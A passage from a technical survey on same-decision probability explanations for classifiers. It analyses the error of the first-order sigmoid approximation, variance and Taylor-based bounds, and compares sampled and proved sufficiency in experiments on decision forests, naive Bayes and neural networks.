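where k runs from 0 to d. Their circuit algorithm computes each of these averages exactly. They recommend choosing α close to the expected log-odds, μ. If α equals μ, the term for k = 1 is zero, because the log-odds lie above and below their own average by equal amounts overall. The first-order approximation is therefore σ(μ), the sigmoid of the expected log-odds.

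Wang and colleagues use σ(μ) whenever they report an expected prediction for their decision forests. They also put it into the bound formula and plot the result beside the log-odds bound. With T and U as probabilities, this first-order bound is

(σ(μ) − T) / (U − T)

The theorem does not cover this formula. It requires the average of the sigmoid, and σ(μ) is the sigmoid of the average.

### Which way the error goes

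If a curve bends downwards, the average of its values is at most its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality). The sigmoid bends downwards for positive log-odds and upwards for negative ones. Suppose half the completions have log-odds of 1 and half have log-odds of 3. Their predicted probabilities are 0.731 and 0.953, which average 0.842. The first-order approximation, which is the sigmoid of the average log-odds, gives 0.881, which is too high. For log-odds of −1 and −3, the true average is 0.158 and the approximation is too low, at 0.119.

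*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about logistic regression. σ(μ) overestimates the expected prediction if every completion scores positive and underestimates it if every completion scores negative. Both errors are dangerous because they raise the lower bound on the SDP, the overestimate for a positive decision and the underestimate for a negative one.

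With a threshold of 0.5, however, an explanation whose completions all score positive has an SDP of 1, so no overestimate can push the first-order bound above the true value. The error matters when some completions flip the decision. The log-odds then have both signs, so Jensen's inequality does not apply directly.

We can settle many of these mixed cases by comparing the sigmoid with its tangent at μ. Because the tangent is a straight line, its average over the completions is its value at their mean score μ, which is σ(μ). If the sigmoid lies on or below the tangent at every completion's score, then σ(μ) cannot underestimate the sigmoid's average. When μ is positive, the sigmoid stays on or below the tangent for all scores down to some negative crossing point.

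In the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed at +, μ is 0.454 and the crossing point is about −0.93. The lowest log-odds of any completion is −0.623, which is above the crossing point, so σ(μ) must overestimate the expected prediction. It is 0.612, while the true value is 0.599. The crossing point falls quickly as μ grows. At μ = 4 it is about −52, far below any log-odds that most classifiers produce.

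The approximation can still be too low if a few completions have very negative log-odds. In an earlier example, 95% of completions have log-odds of 2 and 5% have log-odds of −10. The average is 1.4, whose sigmoid is 0.802, but the expected prediction is 0.837. The completions at −10 lower the average log-odds a lot but the average probability only a little.

### A bound of 0.964 on an SDP of 0.6

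Suppose an explanation leaves two kinds of completion. The log-odds are +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The decision threshold is 0 in log-odds, or 0.5 as a probability. The true SDP is 0.6, and the expected log-odds are 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True SDP | 0.600 |
| Log-odds bound, 4/10 | 0.400 |
| Exact expected prediction | 0.603 |
| Bound from the exact expected prediction, with U = 1 | 0.205 |
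| First-order approximation, σ(4) | 0.982 |
| First-order bound, with U = 1 | 0.964 |

Both proved bounds are below the true value of 0.6, as they must be. From the first-order bound, one would conclude that the explanation is more than 96% sufficient, although it fails on two completions in five.

The sigmoid is nearly flat beyond about 4, so completions scoring +10 have barely higher probabilities than completions scoring +4 would. On the log-odds scale, though, their extra 6 points more than offset the negative scores. Averaging the scores before applying the sigmoid therefore gives an average well above zero, which the sigmoid maps to a probability near 1.

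The same error can make a search return the worse explanation. Another explanation, whose completions all have log-odds of 2, has an SDP of 1 and an expected prediction of 0.881, against 0.603 for this one. The first-order approximation reverses their ranking, giving 0.982 for this explanation and 0.881 for the other. Because the sigmoid is increasing, ranking explanations by σ(μ) gives the same order as ranking them by μ, so a search that uses the approximation maximizes the expected log-odds instead of the expected prediction.

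In the intrusion detector, the first-order approximation does little harm. For S1 and S2, with T = 0.55 and U = 0.806, it gives a bound of 0.241. This is higher than the proved bounds of 0.191 and 0.207 but happens to be below the SDP of 0.530. The proved bounds are so far below the SDP that the error doesn't close the gap. However, one can't be sure that 0.241 is below the SDP without already knowing the SDP.

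### When the first-order bound is safe

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and we know only the expected log-odds μ, which are positive, and an upper limit U on the log-odds. The log-odds bound, μ/U, is the best possible bound from these two numbers, so any formula that gives more will be wrong for some set of completions. The first-order bound is therefore guaranteed exactly when it is at most μ/U.

If the first-order bound uses 1 as its upper limit on the probability scale, it simplifies to

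2σ(μ) − 1 = (1 − e^−μ)/(1 + e^−μ) = tanh(μ/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The first-order bound is guaranteed exactly when

tanh(μ/2) ≤ μ/U

In that case the log-odds bound is at least as high, so the first-order bound adds nothing.

For positive μ, tanh(μ/2) is always below μ/2. The condition therefore holds for every μ if U is at most 2, which means that the classifier never gives any completion a probability above 0.881. For larger limits it fails over almost the whole range:

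| Limit U (log-odds) | Not guaranteed for μ between | μ with the largest excess | First-order bound there | Lowest possible SDP there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 2.58 | 1.32 | 0.577 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0 and 3.83 | 1.76 | 0.707 | 0.441 |
| 6 | 0 and 5.97 | 2.29 | 0.816 | 0.382 |
| 10 | 0 and 9.999 | 2.89 | 0.894 | 0.289 |

The SDP can come arbitrarily close to the values in the last column. A classifier that sometimes reaches log-odds of 10 could therefore have a first-order bound of 0.894 and an SDP of 0.29.

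One might hope to improve matters by replacing the limit of 1 with the sigmoid of U, which is the tighter limit. For a proved bound this always helps. For the first-order bound it removes the only protection, because the slack in the limit of 1 was what absorbed the approximation error. The formula becomes

tanh(μ/2) / tanh(U/2)

Because tanh is concave for positive values and passes through the origin, this ratio is greater than μ/U whenever 0 < μ < U. The first-order bound with the tighter limit is therefore never guaranteed in that range.

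For example, let μ be 1 and U be 2, which gives a log-odds bound of 0.5. With a limit of 1, the first-order bound is 0.462, which is safe because it is below the log-odds bound. With a limit of σ(2) = 0.881, the first-order bound rises to 0.607, which can exceed the SDP. If 51% of completions have log-odds of 2 and the other 49% have log-odds of about −0.04, the average is 1 but the SDP is only 0.51.

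The same argument applies to thresholds above 0.5, such as the intrusion detector's, because the sigmoid bends downwards all the way from the threshold to U. For a low threshold, the result can be reversed. If the threshold is 0.1 and no completion scores above 0.5, the sigmoid bends upwards over the whole range of possible scores, so the first-order bound is guaranteed to hold. But with expected log-odds of −1, the first-order bound is 0.42 and the log-odds bound is 0.54, so there is again no reason to prefer the approximation.

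### Subtracting a multiple of the variance

If one also knows the variance of the log-odds, one can limit the error of the first-order approximation. The error comes from the sigmoid's curvature, so a limit on the curvature gives a limit on the error. The second derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability. It is largest in size when p is about 0.211 or 0.789, where it equals 1/(6√3), or 0.0962. By Taylor's theorem, the sigmoid at any score s therefore satisfies

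σ(s) ≥ σ(μ) + σ′(μ)(s − μ) − 0.0481 (s − μ)²

where 0.0481 is half of 0.0962. Averaging over the completions removes the middle term and turns the last square into the variance:

Expected prediction ≥ σ(μ) − 0.0481 × variance of the log-odds

Putting the right-hand side into the bound formula gives a proved bound. For the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed, the variance is 0.575, so the expected prediction is at least 0.612 − 0.028 = 0.584. In the counterexample, the variance is 54 and the correction is 2.6, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative, since a probability is always at least zero.

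| | S1 and S2 fixed | S3 and S4 fixed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order bound | 0.241 | 0.740 | 0.964 |
| Bound with the variance correction | 0.133 | 0.724 | none |
| Log-odds bound | 0.207 | 0.688 | 0.400 |
| Chebyshev bound | 0.101 | 0.898 | 0.229 |
| True SDP | 0.530 | 1 | 0.600 |

The correction works well for S3 and S4, where the unfixed sensors are weak and the variance is only 0.081, and the corrected bound is higher than the log-odds bound. But anyone who has the variance can also compute the Chebyshev bound, which is higher still.

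With U = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the corrected bound can never beat the Chebyshev bound, because it depends only on the mean and the variance, and *Signal to Noise Ratio Loss Function* (2021) proves that the one-sided Chebyshev inequality is the tightest possible from those two numbers. The correction can help only with a tighter upper limit, as it does for S1 and S2, where it gives 0.133 against 0.101, but the log-odds bound is still better at 0.207. At a threshold of 0.5, a variance above 10.4 makes the correction useless however high the mean is. With U = 1, certifying an SDP of 0.95 requires a variance below 0.52.

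Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, prove a more general result that gives a smaller correction. Instead of the worst curvature anywhere, they use the function's actual distance from its tangent at μ. For each possible score s, they compute

h(s) = (σ(s) − σ(μ))/(s − μ)² − σ′(μ)/(s − μ)

and multiply the variance by the smallest value of h over the range of scores. (They state this for any twice-differentiable function.) For S1 and S2, the smallest value is −0.038 instead of −0.048, so the lower limit on the expected prediction rises from 0.584 to 0.590. In the counterexample the constant falls to 0.026, but multiplying it by a variance of 54 still gives a correction of 1.4.

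The sharper constant can matter much more for other functions. Liao and Berg drew 100 random numbers between 10 and 100, whose arithmetic mean was 1.154 times their geometric mean. Their method bounded this ratio between 1.075 and 1.331, while the bounds based on the worst curvature were 1.034 and 21.7.

### Why more terms need not help

Since the circuit algorithm can compute averages of higher powers, adding more terms of the Taylor series seems a natural improvement. Expanding around μ gives these approximations to the expected prediction:

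| Order | S1 and S2 fixed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6116 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.5964 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.5970 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.5994 | −1.806 |
| 5 | 0.5993 | −3.222 |
| Exact | 0.5990 | 0.603 |

For the sensors, the approximation soon settles near the right answer. In the counterexample it moves away after the second order and soon stops being a probability at all. Expanding around 0 is worse. Khosravi and colleagues give the fifth-order formula for that case as an illustration:

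1/2 + M₁/4 − M₃/48 + M₅/480

where Mₖ is the average of the k-th power of the log-odds. In the counterexample M₁ is 4, M₃ is 550 and M₅ is 58,750, so the formula gives an expected prediction of 112.

Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, explains this kind of failure with a simpler function, 1/(x + a). Its Taylor series around 0 converges only for x between −a and a. If a is 1 and x is 2, the function equals 1/3, but the successive approximations are 1, −1, 3 and −5. The series fails at x = 2, even though the function is smooth there, because it converges only up to the distance of the nearest point where the function is infinite, which is x = −1.

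The sigmoid has no infinite values on the ordinary number line, but it does have them among the complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, written i. Its denominator, 1 + e^−s, is zero at s = iπ and s = −iπ. The distance from μ to either point is

√(μ² + π²)

and the Taylor series around μ diverges for any score farther away than that. Sao derives the same radius for the loss function used to train two-class classifiers, where it limits how large a training step one can safely predict from local derivatives. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) also found numerically that the sigmoid's radius grows as the expansion point moves away from 0.

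For S1 and S2, the radius is 3.17 and every completion is within 1.08 of the average. In the counterexample, the radius is 5.09, but the two scores are 6 and 9 away from the average.

A larger radius of convergence does not make the approximation safer at a confident average, because the completions that flip the decision are also farther away. At μ = 4, the series converges only down to log-odds of −1.09, a predicted probability of 0.25. At μ = 10, it converges only down to −0.48. As the average rises, the series starts to fail at less negative log-odds, and the completions it fails on determine whether the SDP falls short.

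Even where the series converges, stopping it after a few terms does not give a bound. For the sensors, the second- and third-order approximations are slightly too low, and the fourth- and fifth-order ones are slightly too high. To prove a bound, one must also bound the sum of the omitted terms.

### Proved limits on the expected prediction

*Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) gives such limits for many functions. It replaces the last coefficient of the Taylor polynomial with an interval, which produces a lower and an upper polynomial. The interval is wide enough that the function provably stays between the two over a chosen range. Averaging each polynomial over the inputs gives a lower and an upper limit on the expected prediction. The lower limit from a second-degree polynomial around μ matches Liao and Berg's.

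More general results also bound the gap between a function's average value and its value at the average input. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (Gao et al., 2017) covers functions that need not be convex, and *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) uses higher moments to tighten simpler bounds.

For the sigmoid, a single straight line gives a useful lower bound on the expected prediction without using the variance. The line starts at the point on the sigmoid at U and is tangent to the curve on the negative side. The sigmoid never falls below this line for scores up to U, so the line's height at μ is a lower bound on the expected prediction. In the counterexample, the line touches the sigmoid at log-odds of −2.44 and has a slope of 0.0739. Its height at 4 is 0.556, compared with the exact expected prediction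 of 0.603. For S1 and S2, the line gives 0.589, which is better than the simple variance correction.

This limit is useful for reporting the expected prediction. It cannot improve the guarantee on the SDP, because it uses only μ and U, and the log-odds bound is already the best possible from those. In the counterexample, the line gives a bound of 0.11 on the SDP, while using the log-odds directly gives 0.4.

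#### Polynomials that fit the whole range

A Taylor polynomial fits the sigmoid very closely near one point and can be far off elsewhere. Other polynomials spread the error over a whole interval. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) uses Chebyshev polynomials for this and proves an explicit limit on the error. If all scores lie between −R and R, some polynomial of degree k is within

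(4R/π) · ρ^−k, where ρ = π/(2R) + √(1 + π²/(4R²))

of the sigmoid at every score. The error shrinks with each added degree for any R, so these polynomials do not break down as the Taylor series does. One can compute the polynomial's exact average from the averages of powers, and the expected prediction is guaranteed to be within the stated error of it.

The required degree depends on how widely the scores are spread. For an error of at most 0.01, degree 6 is enough for S1 and S2, but scores between −10 and 10 require degree 46. Degree 46 may be practical for a pair of matching circuits, because the running time of the moment algorithm grows only with the square of the degree.

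For a tree ensemble, the amount of computation grows quickly with higher powers. Squaring a single tree's output is easy because an input reaches only one of its leaves, so all products of two different leaves are zero, as Khosravi and colleagues show. But the products between trees remain. The six-tree forest for digit images has 297 leaves, so the third power involves up to 2.4 million triples of leaves from different trees. From the sixth power on, the calculation needs combinations of leaves from all six trees, and there could be up to 15 billion of these. With the probabilities of all those combinations, one could compute the exact SDP by adding up the probabilities of those that keep the decision.

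#### Splitting the completions

Liao and Berg tighten their bound by dividing the range of scores into intervals and treating each one separately. For the exponential of a normally distributed variable, using three intervals raises the lower limit on the gap from 0 to 0.409, compared with a true gap of 0.649. Applying this method directly to completions would require the probability that the score falls in each interval. If the threshold is one of the boundaries, those probabilities already determine the SDP.

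One can instead split by the value of an unfixed feature. For each value, the same algorithms give the mean and variance of the log-odds with that feature also fixed, and the feature model gives the value's probability. In the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed, S3 is + with probability 0.520. Applying the variance correction separately to S3 = + and S3 = − gives lower limits of 0.688 and 0.480. Their weighted average is 0.588, slightly better than the 0.584 without the split.

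The gain can be much larger when one feature accounts for most of the variance. Suppose a single feature in the counterexample decides whether the log-odds are +10 or −5. Splitting on it leaves no variance in either part, so the calculation gives the exact expected prediction of 0.603. It also gives the exact SDP, because each part lies entirely on one side of the threshold. But splitting on every unfixed feature is the same as listing all the completions.

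#### Choosing a feature model that fits the classifier

In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi and colleagues avoid the approximation for logistic regression by learning a naive Bayes model of the features that makes the same prediction as the classifier on every complete input. The expected prediction for a partial input is then the naive Bayes probability of the positive class given the fixed features, which takes linear time to compute. The intrusion detector has this property, so its expected prediction of 0.599 was easy to find.

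Infinitely many naive Bayes models match any logistic regression, and Khosravi and colleagues choose the one that fits the data best. This choice affects the expected prediction. In their example with two features, two matching models assign probabilities of 0.23 and 0.06 to the input where both features are 0. When only the first feature is fixed, with value 1, the expected prediction is 0.727 under one model and 0.707 under the other.

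With a matched naive Bayes model, the bound from the expected prediction provably holds again, but only for the SDP under that model, which treats the features as independent within each class. If they are not, the exact calculation may describe the real data less well than an approximate one with a better feature model.

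## How do samples and bounds compare in experiments?

In the most direct comparison, Wang and colleagues (2021) plotted sampled SDPs beside two versions of the bound for the same explanations. They used handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard dataset of 784-pixel digit images, and made every pixel either black or white. Both of their models are tiny by current standards. The classifier, a forest of six decision trees trained with the popular tree-ensemble program XGBoost, labeled 98.6% of the test images correctly. The feature model was a probabilistic circuit with 10,124 nodes, which took about 35 minutes to train.

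They explained 50 random test images both with Anchors, using a required SDP of 0.95, and with their own beam search, which kept the five explanations of each size whose expected log-odds most strongly favoured the decision. They then estimated the SDP of each finished explanation from 10,000 conditional draws. The table gives averages over the 50 images, with standard deviations for the SDP.

| Explanation | Expected log-odds (absolute value) | Sampled SDP |
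|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.75 | 0.66 ± 0.08 |
| Beam search, same size as Anchors | 1.57 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| Beam search, 10 pixels | 3.11 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Beam search, 20 pixels | 3.60 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Beam search, 30 pixels | 3.75 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Anchors reached an SDP of 0.66, far below its target. This is only a modest improvement on an explanation that names no pixels, which would have an SDP of about 0.5 because 3s and 5s are about equally common. Sampling error is far too small to explain the shortfall, and other explanations of the same size reached 0.86. Anchors did not detect the shortfall because it redraws the remaining pixels without accounting for how they depend on the fixed ones.

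The comparison favours the beam search, however, because the same circuit guided the search and then measured the result. If the circuit misrepresents real digits, the SDPs in the table are wrong, and the beam search may have picked explanations whose SDPs are inflated by the errors. Real images could have been used to check the shortest explanations. By the circuit's estimate, about one image in 27 shares the pixels of a typical Anchors explanation. Roughly 12,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images are 3s or 5s, so several hundred would match. A typical 10-pixel explanation would match about 11 images, and a 30-pixel one would usually match none.

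The 30-pixel explanations look sensible. Most of their pixels are in the upper part of the image, where a 3 and a 5 differ, and some are black pixels where the other digit would have a stroke. For two misclassified images, Wang and colleagues found that one could guess the classifier's mistake from the explanation alone.

### Searching takes longer than sampling

Anchors took 454 seconds per explanation on average. The beam search took 45 seconds to reach an explanation of the same size and 347 seconds to reach one of 30 pixels. But it ran on 16 threads, so it may have used up to 720 seconds of processor time in those 45 seconds, and it may not need less computation than Anchors.

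The benefit of searching with an exact average is clearer from the running times. A 30-pixel search examines up to 117,600 candidates in 347 seconds, or about three milliseconds per candidate. Drawing 10,000 completions for each candidate instead would take about 33 hours at 10,000 draws per second, or about two hours if divided perfectly among 16 threads. After the search, one more second of sampling gives the SDP of the chosen explanation to within about 0.01.

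### The bounds on the same images

Wang and colleagues plotted the sampled SDP, the log-odds bound and the first-order bound for explanations of 1 to 30 pixels, averaging each over the 50 images. The sampled SDP is high for most sizes, but the log-odds bound gives a comparable guarantee only for some of the larger explanations.

With a threshold of 0, the log-odds bound for a positive decision is the expected log-odds divided by the upper limit U(z). Adding pixels raises the expected log-odds and can also lower U(z) by ruling out some of the leaves with the highest weights. Both changes increase the bound. If U(z) is 5, raising the expected log-odds from 1.57 to 3.75 increases the bound from 0.31 to 0.75. If the extra pixels also lower U(z) to 4, the bound rises to 0.94.

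The experiment used the loose upper limit from adding up the best leaves, so a search for the true maximum could have raised the curve. But even with the exact maximum, the bound can be far below the SDP. In the linear classifier with 1,000 features from Subercaseaux and colleagues, fixing the first feature gives an SDP above 0.999999. The weighted sum averages 1,499.5, its maximum is 1,999 and the threshold is 1,250, so the bound from the average is 249.5/749, or 0.33. The sum reaches its maximum only if 999 fair coins all land heads, which practically never happens, but the formula doesn't account for how unlikely that is. The one-sided Chebyshev bound uses the variance and gives 0.996, close to the 0.9997 that 10,000 agreeing draws would establish.

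With a threshold of 0.5 and an upper limit of 1, the first-order bound is tanh(μ/2), where μ is the expected log-odds. Applying this to the averages in the table gives:

| Explanation | First-order bound | Sampled SDP | Guaranteed only if U(z) is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.36 | 0.66 | 2.09 |
| Beam search, same size | 0.66 | 0.86 | 2.39 |
| Beam search, 10 pixels | 0.91 | 0.99 | 3.40 |
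| Beam search, 20 pixels | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.80 |
| Beam search, 30 pixels | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.93 |

The first-order bound is below the sampled SDP in every row, and closer to it for longer explanations. But the last column shows that the guarantee is weak. For a typical 30-pixel explanation, the bound is certain to hold only if the classifier gives no completion a probability above 0.981.

The average SDP can also exceed the average bound even when the bound fails for some images. Suppose the first-order bound is 0.90 for all 50 images, while the SDP is 0.99 for 45 of them and 0.70 for the other five. The average SDP is 0.96, yet the bound is wrong for a tenth of the images. Shading around the curves shows how much each quantity varies between images, but not how often the bound exceeds the SDP. Measuring that requires comparing the two numbers for each image, and even 50 images without a failure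 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

Taking absolute values causes a further problem. Wang and colleagues do this because the log-odds are negative for images classified as 3s. But if an explanation's expected log-odds favor the wrong digit, taking the absolute value makes this look like confidence in the right one. This is most likely for the Anchors explanations, whose expected log-odds are closest to zero.

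### Census records

The second dataset, "adult", is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues again trained a small forest, with 255 leaves and 84.2% accuracy, and a circuit with 22,899 nodes.

| Explanation | Average number of features (of 11) | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest strictly sufficient | 4.30 | 1 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Beam search, about the same size | 2.17 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
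| Beam search, 1 feature | 1.00 | 0.88 ± 0.19 |
| Beam search, 2 features | 2.00 | 0.95 ± 0.08 |
| Beam search, 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| Beam search, 4 features | 3.96 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |

The shorter explanations apply to many more people. The fixed values of a two-feature explanation have a typical probability of one in 48, compared with about one in 1,200 for a strictly sufficient explanation.

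Here Anchors reaches its target and does slightly better than the beam search. Several differences between the datasets may explain this. Most people in the census data earn less than $50,000, so for them even an empty explanation would often have a high SDP. Anchors also redraws only about nine features, many of them weakly related, using values from real records. In a digit image, it redraws hundreds of pixels that depend strongly on their neighbours. The experiment changed all these conditions at once, so it cannot show which matters most.

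The digit images also show that lengthening an explanation may improve it only slightly. Going from 10 to 30 pixels raises the SDP from 0.99 to 1.00 but makes the fixed values about 120 times less probable. The expected prediction, on the scale of the first-order approximation, rises only from 0.957 to 0.977.

### Accuracy does not test the approximation

Khosravi and colleagues had tested the first-order approximation earlier, in their 2019 work on pairs of circuits. They hid some pixels in images of digits and clothing, and classified the incomplete images by the approximate expected prediction. This was more accurate than filling the gaps with average or median values, or with the single most probable completion. Their digit classifier was 99.4% accurate on complete images, so it was not an unusually weak model.

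The result supports averaging over completions, but it doesn't measure the error introduced by the sigmoid. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, σ(μ) passes the threshold exactly when μ is at least 0, so accuracy would be the same without the sigmoid. The same is true with ten classes if the classifier picks the class with the highest score, because the sigmoid never changes the order of the scores. An approximate prediction of 0.982 therefore counts as correct for a positive example even if the true expected prediction is 0.603. One could test the approximation as a probability by sampling completions, averaging their predicted probabilities and comparing the average with σ(μ). One could test the first-order bound by comparing it with the sampled SDP.

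Khosravi and colleagues also compared exact averages with Monte Carlo on four regression datasets, where the model predicts a number and has no sigmoid. They timed both methods on the same laptop:

| Dataset | Features | Exact average (seconds) | Monte Carlo (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 36 | 13 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Delta | 55 | 24 | 126 | 5.3 |
| Abalone | 71 | 20 | 117 | 5.9 |
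| Elevators | 182 | 31 | 994 | 32 |

Each reported time covers one run of the experiment. With ten proportions of missing features and ten repetitions of each, the Elevators experiment would take about 52 minutes with exact averages and 28 hours with Monte Carlo. Both methods also need the circuit, which took another 35 minutes to learn on this dataset.

The speed ratio depends on how many samples Monte Carlo draws. With 1/32 as many samples, the two methods would be about equally fast on Elevators, but Monte Carlo's standard error would be 5.7 times as large. The exact method also computes only an average, not an SDP.

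### Comparing with exact answers

Decision trees allow a stricter test, because their exact SDP is easy to compute when the features are uniform. Izza and colleagues used an exact method to find the smallest explanations with an SDP of at least 0.90. They compared these with explanations from their own algorithm, which drops features one at a time using sampled SDPs. On "letter", a dataset of printed letters, both kinds averaged 7.7 features and an SDP of 0.977. The exact method took 16.4 seconds per explanation and the sampling method took 0.25. On "adult", the times were 4.6 and 0.17 seconds.

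The exact method has slower reported times on all eight datasets, although the text describes it as faster. Most of the other method's speed advantage probably comes from the search, not the sampling. The exact method has to prove that no smaller explanation exists, while the other makes a single pass through the features.

On one dataset, "texture", the sampled explanations averaged 5.3 features, slightly fewer than the 5.4 for the supposedly smallest explanations. Sampling error could cause this by making the method accept an explanation whose true SDP is just below 0.90.

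#### Counting totals for naive Bayes

Izza and Marques-Silva computed exact SDPs for naive Bayes classifiers with uniform features in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*. They rounded each feature's contribution to the log-odds to three decimal places and scaled it to a whole number. Many completions then have the same total, and an algorithm can count how many reach each total without listing them. The general problem is NP-hard, but the hard cases need numbers with many digits.

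One example has four features, each with the value 1, 2 or 3, and a positive decision when the values add up to at least 8. After two features, there are three ways to get a total of 4: 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1. The algorithm stores only the number of ways to reach each total and combines it with the values of the next feature. After all four features, 50 of the 81 completions add up to at least 8, so the empty explanation of a positive decision has an SDP of 0.617.

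The running time grows with the range of possible totals, and each extra decimal place makes that range about ten times as large. On the mushroom dataset "agaricus", an explanation took 1.3 seconds on average with three decimals and 10.1 seconds with four. Rounding to three decimals barely changed the classifiers' accuracy.

Izza and Marques-Silva started with strictly sufficient explanations and shortened those with more than seven features, as long as the same-decision probability (SDP) stayed at or above 0.95. The average explanation on "agaricus" shrank from 10.3 features to 5.3, with an SDP of 0.966. On "chess" it shrank from 12.1 to 5.5, with an SDP of 0.979, but 36% of the explanations still had more than seven features.

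Three of the studies explained classifiers trained on the "adult" data and also reported the size of strict explanations:

| Study | Classifier | How the other features are redrawn | Strict explanation | Shorter explanation | SDP of the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six-tree XGBoost forest | From a learned circuit | 4.3 of 11 features | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Izza and colleagues | Random forest | Uniformly | 5.6 of 12 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
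| Izza and Marques-Silva | Naive Bayes | Uniformly | 6.8 of 13 | 5.9 | 0.99 |

All three studies found shorter explanations with a high SDP, but the sizes are not directly comparable. The studies used different classifiers and data preparation, and the naive Bayes study did not shorten explanations of seven or fewer features. An explanation with an SDP of 0.97 under uniform redraws could also have a very different SDP under a learned model.

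### Neural networks

Experiments on neural networks mostly use simple resampling or measure a quantity related to the same-decision probability (SDP). Yang plans to test SDP methods on large real-world datasets in 2026 and 2027.

Izza and colleagues used approximate model counting to explain binarized networks, whose internal signals are all +1 or −1. Of the seven pairs of digits that the networks had to tell apart, 0 and 8 took the longest. For the other six pairs, every explanation finished within the ten-minute limit. The average time per pair was between 28 and 169 seconds, and the explanations had 9 to 13 pixels. In preliminary tests, sampling was much faster and gave similar results for a required SDP of up to 0.97.

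In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output an explanation with each prediction. During training, the network makes a second prediction after the features outside its explanation are changed. The training penalizes differences between the two predictions, and it also penalizes long explanations. The paper compares this approach with three other methods applied to ordinary networks: Anchors, a gradient-based search, and SIS, which searches for small sufficient subsets.

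On MNIST, with all ten digits, they measured the share of test images for which the explanation remained sufficient. They replaced the other pixels either with uniformly random values or with zeros, which are black:

| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Sufficient with random pixels | Sufficient with black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
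| Gradient-based search | 40.4% | 94.1% | 16.7% |
| Network trained with random pixels | 0.65% | 99.1% | not measured |
| Network trained with black pixels | 23.7% | not measured | 96.5% |

The Anchors explanations look good with random pixels and very poor with black ones, although the explanations and the classifier are the same in both cases. Neither column gives the SDP under a realistic model of digits, and that value could be quite different from both.

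The network trained with random pixels needs only about five unchanged pixels, which seems too few to identify one of ten digits. It may have learned to recognize which pixels were left unchanged, because pure black and white stand out among random greys. Its choice of pixels could then signal the digit to the network when it makes its second prediction. The network would find this signal harder to detect in a test that redrew the other pixels realistically.

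The text experiments used BERT, a language model with far more parameters than the classifiers above, and replaced the words outside the explanation at random. On movie reviews, Anchors explanations contained 1.1% of the text and were sufficient for 89% of the inputs. On SNLI, where the model chooses among three possible relations between two sentences, they contained 10% of the text but were sufficient for only 35% of the inputs, about the level of guessing. The specially trained models' explanations were sufficient for over 95% of the inputs on both datasets, but included about half of the text.

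The trained models produce an explanation in about a millisecond. Anchors took 22 seconds on average for a movie review and exceeded a ten-minute limit for a fifth of the reviews. The models must first be retrained, which takes about twice as much computation as usual training and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on the two text datasets. As with the retraining that Hase and colleagues propose, the explanations describe only the retrained model.

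#### Samples against certificates on larger models

The closest comparison between sampling and proved bounds on larger neural networks uses the stability rate, which is measured by revealing features instead of redrawing them. Jin and colleagues sampled this rate for three image classifiers on 2,000 photographs and for RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. They compared the results with certificates for smoothed classifiers, which average over masked inputs that keep each feature with probability λ.

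The certificates can cover at most 1/(2λ) extra features. For an image of 196 patches, that is one patch when λ = 0.5, two when λ = 0.25 and four when λ = 0.125. Covering more patches requires heavier smoothing, which lowers accuracy further. Sampling gave useful guarantees at much larger radii.

A certificate guarantees that no selection of extra patches within its radius changes the prediction, while a sampled rate allows some selections to change it. The certificates are also weak, for a reason similar to that for the log-odds bound. They rely on a single limit on how quickly the smoothed classifier's output can change anywhere, so they have to allow for the worst case even if the output changes much less around the image being explained.
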